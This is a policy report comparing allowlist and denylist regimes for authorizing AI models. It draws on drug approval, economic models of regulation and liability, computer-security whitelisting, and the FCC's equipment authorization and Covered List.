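# Allowlists and denylists for authorizing AI models

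## What an allowlist and a denylist of AI models would be

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training the program on data. A government can control which models people may use through two basic kinds of rule. An allowlist permits people to deploy only the models a regulator has approved, while a denylist permits them to deploy any model a regulator has not prohibited. Deploying a model means making it available for use, whether inside a product, over the internet or as a file for others to run. US law already has rules of both kinds. A company needs approval before it sells a new drug or a new type of aircraft, while export law names particular foreign companies that Americans may not supply without a licence.

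### The default rule

An allowlist makes it illegal to deploy a model the regulator has not ruled on, while a denylist allows it. If the regulator had ruled on every model, the two lists would have the same effect. But most models would be undecided, because no agency could rule on more than a small fraction of them. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, reports that Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, held more than 120,000 in 2023.

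The default determines who has to act and who has to prove what. Under an allowlist, the developer applies and supplies the evidence. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving advanced models, describes a regime in which a firm cannot market a product until a regulator has explicitly approved it, based on experiments that show it is safe. Under a denylist, the regulator has to find the model, investigate it and make the case against it. If the regulator does nothing, perhaps because it is overloaded or has never heard of the model, an allowlist keeps the model off the market, which is a mistake if the model is safe. A denylist leaves it on the market, which is a mistake if the model is dangerous.

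Until 1938, American drug makers could sell new drugs without prior approval. In 1937, *Certified Safe* recounts, the firm S.E. Massengill checked a new liquid form of a common strep drug for flavour, appearance and fragrance, then shipped 633 crates of it. The liquid contained a poison used in antifreeze. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to get the drug back, and more than 100 people had died by the time they recovered the last of it. Congress then required companies to prove a drug was safe before selling it. This meant the FDA had to do its work before the sale and for every applicant, including those whose drugs were harmless.

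### Hosted, open-weight and derivative models

The FDA could collect the bottles, but whether a regulator can recall an AI model depends on how the developer released it.

A hosted model runs on its provider's servers and answers requests that users send there, so the provider can switch it off. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how this happened worldwide to two leading US models for 18 days in June 2026 because of the US government. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download, copy and run. *Certified Safe* points out that the weights amount to a single computer file, and that having this file is functionally the same as having trained the model, without spending hundreds of millions of dollars. A ban issued after the weights are published can bind companies that obey the law, but it cannot recall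 the copies already made.

A derivative model is made from another model. The usual methods are further training on new data (fine-tuning), compression, merging the weights of two models, and training a new model on an older model's outputs (distillation). Derivatives are common and cheap to make, and they are the main reason it is hard to decide what counts as a separate model.

Both lists depend on safety evaluation, which tests what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. Guha and colleagues compare it with crash testing, which works because engineers can reproduce the kinds of accident that cars have. A general-purpose model has no fixed use to reproduce. Its abilities can also grow after the test, when someone fine-tunes it, finds a better way of prompting it or connects it to other software.

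### What every list has to settle

Whoever writes a list must decide what kind of thing each entry names. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* describes three kinds used in US export controls. The Commerce Control List names more than 3,000 items, from chips to software. The Entity List names companies and individuals. A third set of rules applies to any item if the exporter knows or suspects that it will go into, for example, missiles or biological weapons. A list of AI models could name a model, a single version, a whole category, a company or a use. An entry for a company covers everything the company makes, but may miss the same weights if someone else uploads them under another name. An entry for a version is exact but goes out of date with the next update. Export controls give little guidance on open-weight models, because they generally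 don't cover software that its makers have published without restrictions.

The second choice is the stage: training, release, sale or use. Anderljung and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, liken a licence for deployment to the approval of a drug. They think it may be too late for the most dangerous models. Thieves can take a model before release, developers use models internally and try them out on small groups, and some developers may never release a model widely at all. *Certified Safe* accordingly starts its process before training, with these steps:

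1. The developer applies for permission to train, giving a timeline, the abilities it expects the model to gain and its security measures.
2. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for legal deployment and the developer plans an experiment to meet each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. The regulator issues a deployment card with the conditions of use and the safety duties that continue after release.

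A denylist is hard to apply before a model exists, because a regulator cannot ban the model by name and would have to ban a category instead.

Someone must also be responsible for complying. The developer is the obvious choice, but a poor one if it is abroad or has already published the model's weights. The responsibility could instead fall on the cloud companies that run models, the app stores that distribute them or the people who use them. Guha and colleagues note that Microsoft's 2023 proposal would have licensed data centres as well as large models. Each step from developers towards users gives the regulator more parties to supervise.

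Finally, a statute has to set rules for changing the list, including who may propose an entry, on what evidence, and how a company can get an entry reversed. It also has to specify whether an approval lasts until a set date, until the regulator withdraws it, or until the model changes. The last option is difficult to apply because developers update deployed models often, and an update can alter behaviour in ways that matter. The FDA, which had approved over 500 medical devices containing AI by October 2022, has begun to let manufacturers describe future changes in advance so that the first approval covers them. According to Guha and colleagues, such a plan can cover updates over time but not a move to a new setting or patient population. A denylist raises the similar question of whether a ban on one version covers the repaired version that follows.

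### Mixed forms

Most real regimes mix allowlists and denylists. One common mixture bans a category of products but exempts named ones, so it works as an allowlist within the category and a denylist outside it. The US telecom regulator does this with some equipment on its Covered List, a list of equipment and services it treats as an unacceptable security risk.

Another mixture requires approval only for models above a threshold. *Certified Safe* would set the threshold by the amount of computation used in training. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required safety plans rather than approval, used a similar threshold of 10^26 mathematical operations, and a later amendment added a training cost of at least $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, object that no research tied that number of operations to catastrophic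 risk. In September 2024, the month the bill was vetoed, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many of the leading models at mathematics and coding and was almost certainly below the threshold. It is also unclear which computation to count if a training run fails and restarts, or if a developer uses one model to write training data for another. A threshold could instead be based on dangerous abilities, but that would give developers a reason not to look for them.

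A third way to mix the two lists is to approve applications by default after a deadline. Under the 1938 drug law, according to an FDA history of its work, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency intervened. The law was formally an allowlist, but it worked much like a denylist with a waiting period because the agency had to act to block a drug. In 1962 Congress gave the FDA 180 days for the review and ended automatic approval, so a new drug needed an affirmative decision.

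### One model under both rules

Suppose a company called Norfield trains a general-purpose model, Tern. It offers Tern as a hosted service and also publishes the weights.

Under an allowlist, Norfield must apply, submit test results and wait for approval before first releasing Tern. Guha and colleagues report that the median review of a standard drug application took 10.1 months in 2018. At that pace, Tern's successor might well be ready before Tern reached customers. Under a denylist, Norfield releases Tern the day it is finished, and the regulator may learn of the release from the news.

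A month later Norfield updates Tern. If the allowlist approves each version, Norfield has to apply twelve times a year if it updates Tern every month. If the allowlist approves models, Norfield can release the update without review, however much it changes Tern's behaviour. A change plan like the FDA's would fall between these two approaches. Under a denylist, Norfield doesn't have to do anything before releasing the update, because nobody has banned Tern.

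Then a customer that makes hospital software downloads Tern and fine-tunes it on its own records. Under an allowlist, the fine-tuned copy is illegal unless Tern's approval covers derivatives. If it does, the customer could train away Tern's safeguards and still have an approved model. Otherwise, every customer that fine-tunes Tern has to apply for approval. Under a denylist, the copy is legal, but if the regulator later bans Tern, it has to work out which of several thousand models with different names are derived from Tern.

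Six months later, a researcher finds a prompt that gets Tern to write working attacks on electricity grid software. The allowlist regulator already has a file on Tern's tests and the developer's commitments and can suspend the approval, whereas the denylist regulator has to open a case, and Tern stays legal until the regulator decides. Once either regulator acts, Norfield can shut down the hosted service within hours, but downloaded copies keep running under both rules. For Tern's published weights, then, the allowlist's advantage is almost entirely the chance that testing before release would have found the flaw.

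### The licensing debate and its rivals

The AI version of this argument developed in 2023. That May, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most powerful systems and could "take that license away", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published their *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). It would require companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, to register with an independent body and maintain programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. Anderljung and colleagues supported licences only for the highest-risk activities and thought licensing the systems of the day could be excessive. Altman's emphasis later shifted, and by 2025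 he was asking for regulation that "does not slow us down", according to Fortune (2025). The idea still has supporters. In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called for an approval system modelled on the FDA's, as Shibu (2026) reported in *He Helped Create Modern AI*.

Guha and colleagues at Stanford wrote the fullest early critique. They compared four tools: disclosure of information about models, registration with the government, licensing, and auditing by outsiders. They defined licensing as permission to do what the law otherwise prohibits, so it corresponds to an allowlist. Registration is more like filing a form, although a registry whose keeper can refuse an entry works much like a licence. They doubted that government had the staff for either. Even registration tends to fail without enforcement. In one sample of US clinical trials, almost 55% broke the rules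 on reporting results, and officials avoided punishing anyone. They thought that unlicensed models would be hard to stop, especially those from outside the United States, and that licensing could favour large companies that could afford the process. They preferred reporting of harmful incidents and government oversight of independent audits.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate developers instead of models, with rules triggered, for example, by spending more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. Their main argument is that companies change more slowly than models do. They compare AI developers to banks, which regulators supervise as institutions because a failure in a bank's processes can make a sound product risky overnight. Some dangers, such as a stolen algorithm or a saboteur on the staff, are not properties of any model. No one would need to define a "new model"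 either, because developers would report major new capabilities at regular intervals, whatever they called their products. If firms tried to split their spending among subsidiaries, Ball and Ramakrishnan say legal tests of common control could address it. They admit they have no very good answer for dangerous models from smaller developers, which is a serious gap for any government worried about open weights. A regulator could still use a list under this approach, by licensing companies instead of models.

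The use-based view regulates what people do with AI, rather than the model or its developer. Lorica (2026) takes this view in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, preferring to apply existing law to AI applications sector by sector. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that users can rarely detect faults that training has introduced into a model, such as a tendency to deceive. They add that use-based rules can apply very broadly. HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, defined a regulated decision so broadly that a small business advertising a job on social media might have needed a written assessment of the platform's algorithm.

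### Four tests

Four tests bear on the choice between an allowlist and a denylist:

- Enforcement cost is what the regulator and the regulated companies spend to make the list work, including the cost of finding models that nobody has declared.
- Effect on innovation covers the useful models that arrive late or never, and the developers who drop out because they cannot afford to comply.
- Evasion is the ease with which somebody can go on deploying an unapproved or prohibited model, for instance by renaming it, fine-tuning it or hosting it abroad.
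- Fit with safety evaluation is the match between what a list needs to know and what tests can establish. An allowlist needs evidence that a model is safe enough to release, and a denylist needs evidence that it is too dangerous to leave on the market.

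## The theory of wrong approvals, wrong refusals and delay

Anyone who regulates AI models can wrongly approve a dangerous model or wrongly refuse a safe one. Delaying a safe model is a milder form of wrong refusal, because people can't benefit from the model until it is approved.

Carpenter and Ting's *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007) gives examples of a wrong approval and a delay in drug regulation. In 2004 Merck withdrew Vioxx, an arthritis drug the FDA had approved, after a trial found that it doubled the rate of heart attacks and strokes. An FDA epidemiologist estimated that the drug had caused 27,000 to 55,000 deaths. A critic of the agency estimated that the late arrival of a single heart drug had caused more than 10,000 American deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting add that the critic used no rigorous statistical method and that they know of nobody who has confirmed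 the number.

Deaths from the lack of a drug are hard to count because the victims rarely know what would have saved them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that this makes officials too cautious. Officials can face a congressional hearing when an approved drug kills someone, but they are seldom held responsible when someone dies for lack of a drug they blocked.

### The cost of one release

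A short formula can compare what society expects to lose on one new model under each list. It uses these quantities:

- p is the chance that the model is dangerous.
- H is the harm a dangerous model does per month.
- d is the number of months until the regulator has listed a dangerous model and people have stopped using it.
- B is the benefit of a safe model per month.
- c is the cost of reviewing a model, and r is the number of months the review takes.
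- a is the share of safe models that the regulator wrongly refuses, and L is the number of months each refusal costs.
- m is the share of dangerous models that the review misses.

H and B count only what this release adds to what people could already do with other models.

Under a denylist, a safe model goes on sale at once and society loses nothing. A dangerous one does harm for d months:

Denylist loss = p·H·d

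Under an allowlist, somebody pays for the review whatever the result. If the model is safe, its users lose r months to the review and, on average, another a·L months to wrong refusals. If it is dangerous and the review misses it, it does the same harm as it would under a denylist:

Allowlist loss = c + (1 − p)·B·(r + a·L) + p·m·H·d

The allowlist is better when its loss is smaller. Subtracting p·m·H·d from both sides gives the condition:

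p·(1 − m)·H·d > c + (1 − p)·B·(r + a·L)

The left side is the harm that review prevents, and the right side is the cost of preventing it.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 1% of new models are dangerous, and each causes $10 billion of harm a month. A safe model is worth $200 million a month. A review costs $5 million, takes one month and misses 30% of the dangerous models. The regulator also refuses 5% of the safe models, and each refusal delays the model by six months.

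The right side then comes to about $262 million, of which $198 million is from the one-month wait, $59 million from wrong refusals and $5 million from the review itself. The left side is $70 million times d, the number of months the regulator takes to get a dangerous model out of use. The two lists break even when d is about 3.75 months. If d is three months, the left side is $210 million and the denylist is better. If d is 24 months, the left side is $1.68 billion and the allowlist is far better.

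Changing one figure at a time moves the break-even point:

| Change | Break-even d, in months |
|---|---|
| None | 3.75 |
| Review takes a week | 1.6 |
| Review takes 10.1 months, the median for a standard drug application in 2018 | 29.5 |
| Review costs $50 million | 4.4 |
| Regulator refuses 30% of safe models | 8.0 |
| Review misses 90% of dangerous models | 26.2 |
| One model in 1,000 is dangerous | 37.8 |
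| A dangerous model does $1 billion of harm a month | 37.5 |

In theory, the choice between an allowlist and a denylist depends on how common and how harmful dangerous models are, how long a ban takes to work, how long review takes and how often it misses dangerous models. Theory doesn't provide values for these quantities, so two people who accept the formula can reach opposite conclusions if one thinks 1% of models are dangerous and the other thinks 0.1%.

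The cost of a review matters little for a model worth $200 million a month, but it determines whether a small model is worth reviewing. A fine-tuned model might have a 0.1% chance of being dangerous and, if dangerous, do $1 million of harm a month. Even if a ban took two years to work, a $5 million review would prevent only about $17,000 of expected harm. At that price, reviewing the 120,000 models that Hugging Face held in 2023 would have cost $600 billion. On these figures, an allowlist that covers every model isn't justified, whether or not reviewing the largest ones is worthwhile.

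### Why open weights lengthen d

The time d includes the time it takes for somebody to notice the danger, for the regulator to decide, and for people to stop using the model. Stopping use takes hours for a hosted model but has no definite end for an open-weight model, whose harm continues until the model is obsolete or its targets have better defences. Derivatives also delay noticing the danger, because they make it harder to trace.

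If d is three months for a hosted model and 24 months for an open-weight one, then on the invented figures the denylist is better by about $52 million for the hosted model, and the allowlist is better by about $1.4 billion for the open-weight one. With d at three months, the allowlist is better only if review misses no more than about 12% of dangerous models, but with d at 24 months it is better even if review misses up to 89%.

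Open weights also make review harder, because users can train away the safeguards that the regulator tested. This raises m and weakens the case for an allowlist, though on these figures m would have to rise a lot to reverse that case.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) treats irreversible release as a special case of a general economic model. When nobody can undo a release, the best policy in their analysis is for the regulator to compare the expected benefit with the expected harm once, before release, and forbid the AI model if the harm is greater. A trial release has no value because the regulator couldn't act on the results.

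### What the formula leaves out

The formula omits the burdens of running a denylist. The regulator would have to watch the market and investigate suspect models, and it would sometimes ban a safe one. Including these burdens would favour the allowlist.

It also treats p as fixed, although developers respond to the rule. In Carpenter and Ting's model, a company knows more about its product than the regulator does, and it can run a public experiment, apply for approval or give up. Companies with the worst products give up rather than pay for tests and an application they expect to fail. The regulator still approves some products just below the standard because it can't tell them from those just above it. So an allowlist lowers p among the models submitted for review, but it also loses some good models whose early tests went badly.

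A denylist can discourage developers from looking for danger. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, model a company that must divide its resources between building a product and investigating its harms, while the regulator can act only after the product is on sale. If the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown, a company that finds harm is fined and gains nothing, so it doesn't look. The threat of a ban without proof can give the company a reason to investigate, because evidence might save the product. But if the fine for a known harm takes all the profit, that reason disappears. Figueroa and colleagues would reserve bans without proof mainly for products with very large expected harm, although wider use could lead more companies to investigate.

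Regulators can learn things from a product's use that tests before release do not reveal. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies activities that are costly to undo and whose harm becomes clearer only after they begin. It examines when a regulator should promise not to reopen its decision. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Loseto, Henry and Ottaviani, 2022) concludes that a regulator that requires authorization should grant it leniently. This advice is safer to follow for hosted AI models than for those with published weights, because later evidence is useful only if somebody can still withdraw the model.

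H is an average, so it can obscure a small chance of catastrophe. Suppose a dangerous model also has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs $10 trillion before any regulator could ban it. If p is 1%, this adds $1 billion to the expected loss from each release, and a review that catches 70% of dangerous models prevents $700 million of it. The allowlist would then be better no matter how quickly a denylist worked. But this result depends entirely on a small probability that nobody knows how to measure, and assuming a different probability can lead to almost any conclusion.

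Finally, dangerous models also have benefits, which the formula should subtract from H. For example, a model that can break into software can also find the flaws that need repair. On the invented figures, a benefit of $200 million a month would reduce H by only 2%, but subtracting the benefit could change the decision for a model whose harms and benefits are close.

### Regulation before harm and liability after it

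A government could also let developers release what they like and make them pay for any harm. Economists usually compare prior approval with this alternative rather than with a denylist.

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) considers a company that spends x on care. The more it spends, the lower the probability π(x) that it causes harm h. The socially optimal level of care minimises x + π(x)·h. A company that faces only lawsuits minimises x + π(x)·q·min(h, y), where q is the chance that somebody sues and y is the value of its assets. It therefore takes too little care if it might escape a lawsuit or couldn't pay the damages. For example, a developer with $5 billion in assets might be able to cause $20 billion of harm, and its victims might sue successfully half the time. If it causes that harm, it expects to pay $2.5 billion, an eighth of the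 total.

Regulation has a different weakness in Shavell's model. The regulator can't see how much harm each company might do, so it sets one standard for all companies. The standard is right for the average company, too strict for safer ones and too lax for riskier ones. Regulation does better than liability when companies are alike, or when they are unlikely to be sued or have few assets. Using both is often best, because liability pushes the riskier companies to do more than the standard requires, so the regulator can set a lower standard. Very weak liability adds nothing to regulation.

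Shavell's companion paper, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), adds administrative cost to the comparison. It concludes that government should directly constrain activities with serious hazards to health or the environment, while liability should mainly govern ordinary accidents. The same division makes sense for AI. Developers know their models better than officials do, which favours liability for everyday errors. But victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used, and the damage could exceed what any developer owns. Shavell's argument supports a safety standard that companies must meet in advance, but it doesn't show that an agency must approve each model.

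Figueroa and colleagues summarise an earlier study, by Immordino and others, with a similar result for new products. In that study, low-risk products are best left unregulated, and rising fines are best for more dangerous ones. Authorization is best when harm is likely and the law limits the size of fines.

Guerreiro and colleagues add disagreement between the developer and the regulator about the risk. In their theory, a developer bears only a small part of the harm its model does to the public, so it releases too much. Charging it for the full harm would solve this if the two agreed on the danger, but an optimistic developer expects the charge to be small and releases the model anyway. A tax before release could correct for the optimism only if the regulator knew what the developer believed, but developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

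Their solution is a form of allowlist with two stages:

1. If the risk is uncertain enough, the regulator limits the first release to a test group. The group is larger when the information is worth more compared with the harm the test might do.
2. After the test, the regulator opens the model to everyone or orders its withdrawal.

The regulator can use this procedure without knowing the developer's beliefs, and it still works when developers can't pay for all the harm. But the result assumes that welfare is measured by the regulator's beliefs and that developers are never more worried than society. If the regulator is wrong, the procedure enforces its mistake. The regulator must also be able to reverse a release, so the procedure suits hosted models.

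### Default deny in computer security

Computer security has used both kinds of list for decades. Security specialists call an allowlist rule "default deny" and a denylist rule "default permit". In *Guide to Application Whitelisting*, Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone (2015) advise US federal agencies on programs that let a computer run only approved software. They contrast these with antivirus programs, which block known threats and allow everything else. Allowlisting can be much better at stopping malicious software that nobody has seen before, because it doesn't have to recognise the threat.

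Marcus Ranum, a security engineer, argued more bluntly for allowlists in a 2005 essay, *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*. A typical antivirus program listed more than 75,000 viruses, while Ranum had about 30 legitimate programs installed. Listing the 30 was less work, and the list of bad programs was growing by hundreds a month.

If most AI models are harmless, the argument from numbers favors a denylist instead. With p at 1%, a complete list of dangerous models would be a hundredth as long as a list of all models. Ranum also knew which programs he needed, whereas a government can't know in advance which models a whole country will find useful. In *Schneier-Ranum Face-Off on Whitelisting and Blacklisting*, Schneier replied to Ranum that denylists suit places where almost everyone may enter, such as a casino that admits everybody except the people in its black book. Allowlists suit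 an office door, which only a few people need to enter, or a computer in a hotel lobby, which only needs to run a few programs.

Sedgewick and colleagues similarly recommend allowlisting for high-risk computers, and find it most practical where one organisation manages the machines and the software seldom changes. They note that it may need dedicated staff, and advise organisations to test how the system handles updates before relying on it. A file name does not reliably identify a program, because an attacker can give a malicious file the same name. A digital signature combined with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, is much more accurate but takes more work to maintain. These conditions fit a ministry or a power company choosing models for its own computers far better than they fit the public market.

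Engineers also prefer default deny because they are more likely to notice its mistakes. If an allowlist wrongly blocks a program, the user complains and somebody fixes it, but perhaps nobody notices when a denylist wrongly admits one. This is only partly true of public regulation. A company will complain if the regulator refuses its model, but the people who would have used the model may not know what they lost.

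### The case against prior approval

In spring 2026 the White House considered requiring approval for advanced AI models. Anthropic had just held back Claude Mythos, a model able to find and exploit software flaws, and a senior official suggested that developers might have to prove their systems safe, as drug companies do. Two think-tank critics argued against requiring approval, Castro in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* for the Center for Data Innovation, and Lyons (2026) in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI).

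Castro objects first to the delay. Developers often produce new models within months, but the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review the safety of a new aircraft. With a five-year review, the break-even d in the worked example would be about 14 years, and models would be obsolete before anyone could use them. The best reply is that a legislature can set a deadline. With a two-month review, the break-even d would be 6.6 months, which would still favour an allowlist for most open-weight models.

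In Carpenter and Ting's data on FDA decisions, faster approval was associated with fewer wrong approvals, even though a hurried regulator might be expected to miss more problems. The association was statistically significant in only some of their tests, and better methods of detecting hazards could explain it.

Approval can also encourage innovation. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, point out that courts make mistakes, so companies that face only lawsuits can't predict what they will owe. A safety standard set in advance can bring more companies into the market if meeting it reduces their liability. Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009), in *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*, add that approval can affect how much consumers trust a new product. Either effect would offset some of the harm from delay, but the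 first occurs only if approval protects developers from lawsuits.

Like Guha and colleagues, Lyons worries that requiring approval favours large companies. Lyons adds that a licence is valuable to a company if it keeps rivals out, and so was not surprised that Sam Altman asked for licensing. A government can address this worry by exempting small models, which aren't worth the cost of reviewing anyway. But by Shavell's reasoning, exempting small companies regardless of what they build would be a mistake, because a company with few assets has the least to lose in a lawsuit.

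Even an honest agency may favour large firms. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) shows how this can happen when a regulator that no company has captured learns about products under political pressure. The formula leaves this out because it covers only one release at a time. If approval drives out a competitor, society loses the models that competitor would have made later.

Castro also fears that an allowlist would give officials political leverage. In 2026 Anthropic was in a dispute with the US Department of War, and Castro thinks it would have looked very different if officials could have held up all the company's new models. Published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal would limit this power. Officials also have leverage under a denylist, because they can threaten a ban. The US government got two leading models withdrawn in June 2026 without a general licensing law.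 But officials must act to ban a model, while under an allowlist they can hurt a company by doing nothing. If political refusals raised a to 30%, the break-even d would roughly double, to eight months.

Castro argues that other countries will keep publishing open-weight models, so US rules would burden US companies without keeping dangerous abilities from anyone. Regulators could apply the list to foreign models too, and domestic cloud companies and app stores would have to comply, but a determined attacker could still download the weights. Blocking a domestic model hinders that attacker only until an equivalent appears abroad, so the relevant d can't be longer than the time until then. If that time were under 3.75 months, the denylist would be better on the invented figures even for open weights.

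As an alternative, Castro would give more money to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests models with developers. This could speed up a denylist, because officials would already know about a model's dangerous abilities when it came out. Lyons relies on reputation and lawsuits, and notes that Anthropic held back Mythos without any government order. Guerreiro and colleagues cite the same decision as an example of a developer limiting a release to learn about the risk. In their model, developers sometimes do this voluntarily, but they choose larger test groups than society would want and release some models that society would withdraw.

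Lyons's strongest objection is that nobody can know the risks in advance. A drug has fixed chemical properties, but a language model can receive an almost unlimited range of requests. Even developers with full access to their own models can't predict or eliminate the models' false statements, so a government certificate would give a false sense of security. The reply is that an allowlist only has to catch enough of the dangerous models to justify the delay, not prove each model safe, and for open-weight models that share can be quite small.

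But if tests catch almost nothing, m is close to 1 and the left side of the condition is close to zero, so no realistic value of d would justify the allowlist. False confidence would make matters worse, because people would take fewer precautions with the dangerous models that had passed.

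## How the US telecom regulator authorizes and bars equipment

For decades, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecom regulator, has run an allowlist for devices that emit radio waves, and since 2021 it has also kept a denylist, the Covered List. Its files show what happens when an agency has to define the products on a list, keep up with changes to them and deal with companies that avoid the rules.

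### Approval before sale

Until 1968 the FCC could act against people who used unauthorized radio equipment, but not against the companies that made and sold it. Buyers assumed that anything on sale was legal, and a Senate report called the enforcement problem "tremendous". Congress then gave the FCC power over manufacture, import and sale. The FCC recounts this history in *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain*, an order it adopted in July 2026.

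Today virtually every product that emits radio energy needs authorization before anyone imports or sells it, even if the emissions are only a by-product of its circuits. There are two routes:

- Certification: a laboratory tests the device, and the company sends the results to a certification body, a private organisation that the FCC recognises. If the body approves the device, it gets an identification number, the FCC ID, in a public database.
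- Supplier's declaration of conformity: the company itself makes sure that the product meets the technical rules, and files nothing with the FCC. The FCC created this route to spare makers of personal computers the wait for approval.

Only certification is prior approval in the strict sense. Under the declaration route, companies can sell products without a prior decision by any official, and the FCC has no register of those products. In 1996 the FCC thought a register would add work without improving assurance. It proposed one in July 2026 because it no longer assumes that companies follow the test procedures or that the laboratories are competent.

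The tests the FCC requires mainly measure whether a device would interfere with other radio users. Engineers can measure interference by a fixed procedure, which makes it a good subject for an allowlist. But these tests can't reveal a back door in a chip, and the security check consists mostly of signed statements. Under rules the FCC adopted in 2022, applicants for certification must declare that their equipment is not on the Covered List and state whether they are on it themselves.

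The FCC's order doesn't give the number of authorizations a year or the price of a test. When the agency proposed certification for every drone and consumer router, it asked the public whether this would mean certifying 10,000 products a year, 100,000 or some other number. The FCC can run the system without these figures because private bodies test and certify the equipment, but it has to police those bodies. In the year to July 2026, it removed 28 entities from the system for improper conduct or as security risks. In late 2025, it also took action against five test laboratories, apparently because of Chinese state ownership or control, according to the legal news site Mondaq (2025).

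Certifications don't expire, and a company can make some changes to an approved device without recertifying it. The company generally doesn't have to tell the FCC about changes that don't worsen the radio characteristics it reported, which include most software updates. If a change does worsen them, the company has to file information about it. Two other shortcuts later became loopholes. A second company can sell an "electrically identical" device under its own brand without new tests, and a product that contains an approved modular transmitter, a ready-made radio unit, may need no further approval.

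### A denylist of named companies

The Secure Networks Act, which became law in 2020, requires the FCC to publish the Covered List. The decision to add an entry has to come from Congress, the Commerce Department or national security officials elsewhere in the executive branch, not from the FCC itself.

The first Covered List, from March 2021, named five Chinese companies. It covered all telecom and video surveillance equipment from Huawei and ZTE. It covered equipment from Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera only when used for certain purposes, such as public safety, the security of government buildings and the surveillance of critical infrastructure.

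For the first 20 months, the FCC could still authorize new models of the equipment on the list, even though the government had called that equipment an unacceptable risk. The FCC proposed a ban on such authorizations in June 2021, Congress ordered one that November in the Secure Equipment Act, and the FCC adopted it in November 2022.

The FCC could enforce the ban through the allowlist it already had. Every new Huawei device needed an authorization, so the certification bodies could enforce the ban by refusing it. The FCC also barred listed companies from using the supplier's declaration, which would have let them avoid that check. A denylist of AI models would have no such check unless the government also required approval or registration.

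By June 2026, the entries that ban equipment only for particular uses had blocked new models from Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera for all uses. These companies could get new models authorized for other customers only after the FCC approved a plan to keep the equipment away from the banned uses, and it had approved none.

### Gaps and patches

The FCC adopted further rules in October 2025 and July 2026, and proposed more along with the July rules. Most of these close a gap in earlier rules.

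The 2022 rules addressed the simplest evasions, selling through a subsidiary or under another brand, by covering affiliates and making clear that a new label doesn't change a product's status. Detecting relabeled products is harder. In early 2024, security researchers reported that hackers could view video from Eken doorbell cameras, and an FCC commissioner began to investigate. Twelve days later, according to the FCC, a new company called Converge Beauty obtained its own FCC IDs for identical cameras. It didn't have to submit new tests, and Eken employees had signed its application. Eken was not on the Covered List, but a listed company could use the same method. When a device proves dangerous, the FCC has no quick way to find identical devices sold under other names. A regulator looking for renamed copies of a banned AI model would have the same problem.

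The FCC also had to decide who counts as a device's producer. In October 2025 it told companies that "produced by" generally covers anyone with substantial responsibility for design, development, manufacture or assembly. Eagle Electronics, a US maker of modules, objected to counting a company that supplied only the original design. It argued that this would stop American companies from taking over foreign designs and making them secure. Its competitor Telit Cinterion wanted to count anyone who signs a device's firmware or controls its updates. In July 2026 the FCC asked for comments on both positions. Anyone writing a list of AI models that names companies would face the same question when a US company fine-tunes a Chinese open-weight model.

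Until October 2025, a manufacturer could put a radio module from a listed company, such as Huawei, inside its own product and get the product authorized. The FCC then barred products containing modular transmitters from listed companies, and in July 2026 it extended the ban to "logic-bearing" hardware, which roughly means any part that uses digital techniques and runs at more than 9,000 cycles a second. This includes chips but not screws, simple resistors or plain battery cells. The FCC adapted the definition from an existing one for digital devices after industry groups called the term too vague.

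The component ban took effect on October 13, 2026. About a week later, the FCC barred the first two products under the ban because they contained parts from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary. The law firm Wiley notes in *Covered List Roundup* (2026) that there is no central list of the companies whose components trigger the ban. Manufacturers have to work out for themselves which companies and subsidiaries count.

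The FCC left out software and firmware, citing little support in the public comments and the difficulty of enforcement, but has since proposed to include them. A regulator of AI models couldn't postpone covering software, because AI models are software. Another developer's derivative of a banned model is the closest equivalent to another company's router with a Huawei chip inside.

Another gap was that the 2022 ban applied only to new authorizations, so shops could keep selling older models the FCC had already approved. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a think tank that favours wider bans, told the FCC that these products were often functionally identical to the newly banned ones. The FCC prohibited their import and marketing in a notice of June 26, 2026, more than three and a half years after the ban (*Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau and Office of Engineering and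 Technology*, 2026). Owners may keep using the equipment they have, so nobody has to pay to remove it.

Small dealers objected most. One reported $28,000 of Hikvision inventory and said the brand accounted for all its revenue, and another had $500,000 of inventory. The FCC replied that lost sales did not outweigh national security and that other suppliers were available. But it limited the ban for Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera to the uses on the Covered List, so a dealer can still sell an old Hikvision camera to a corner shop but not to a police station.

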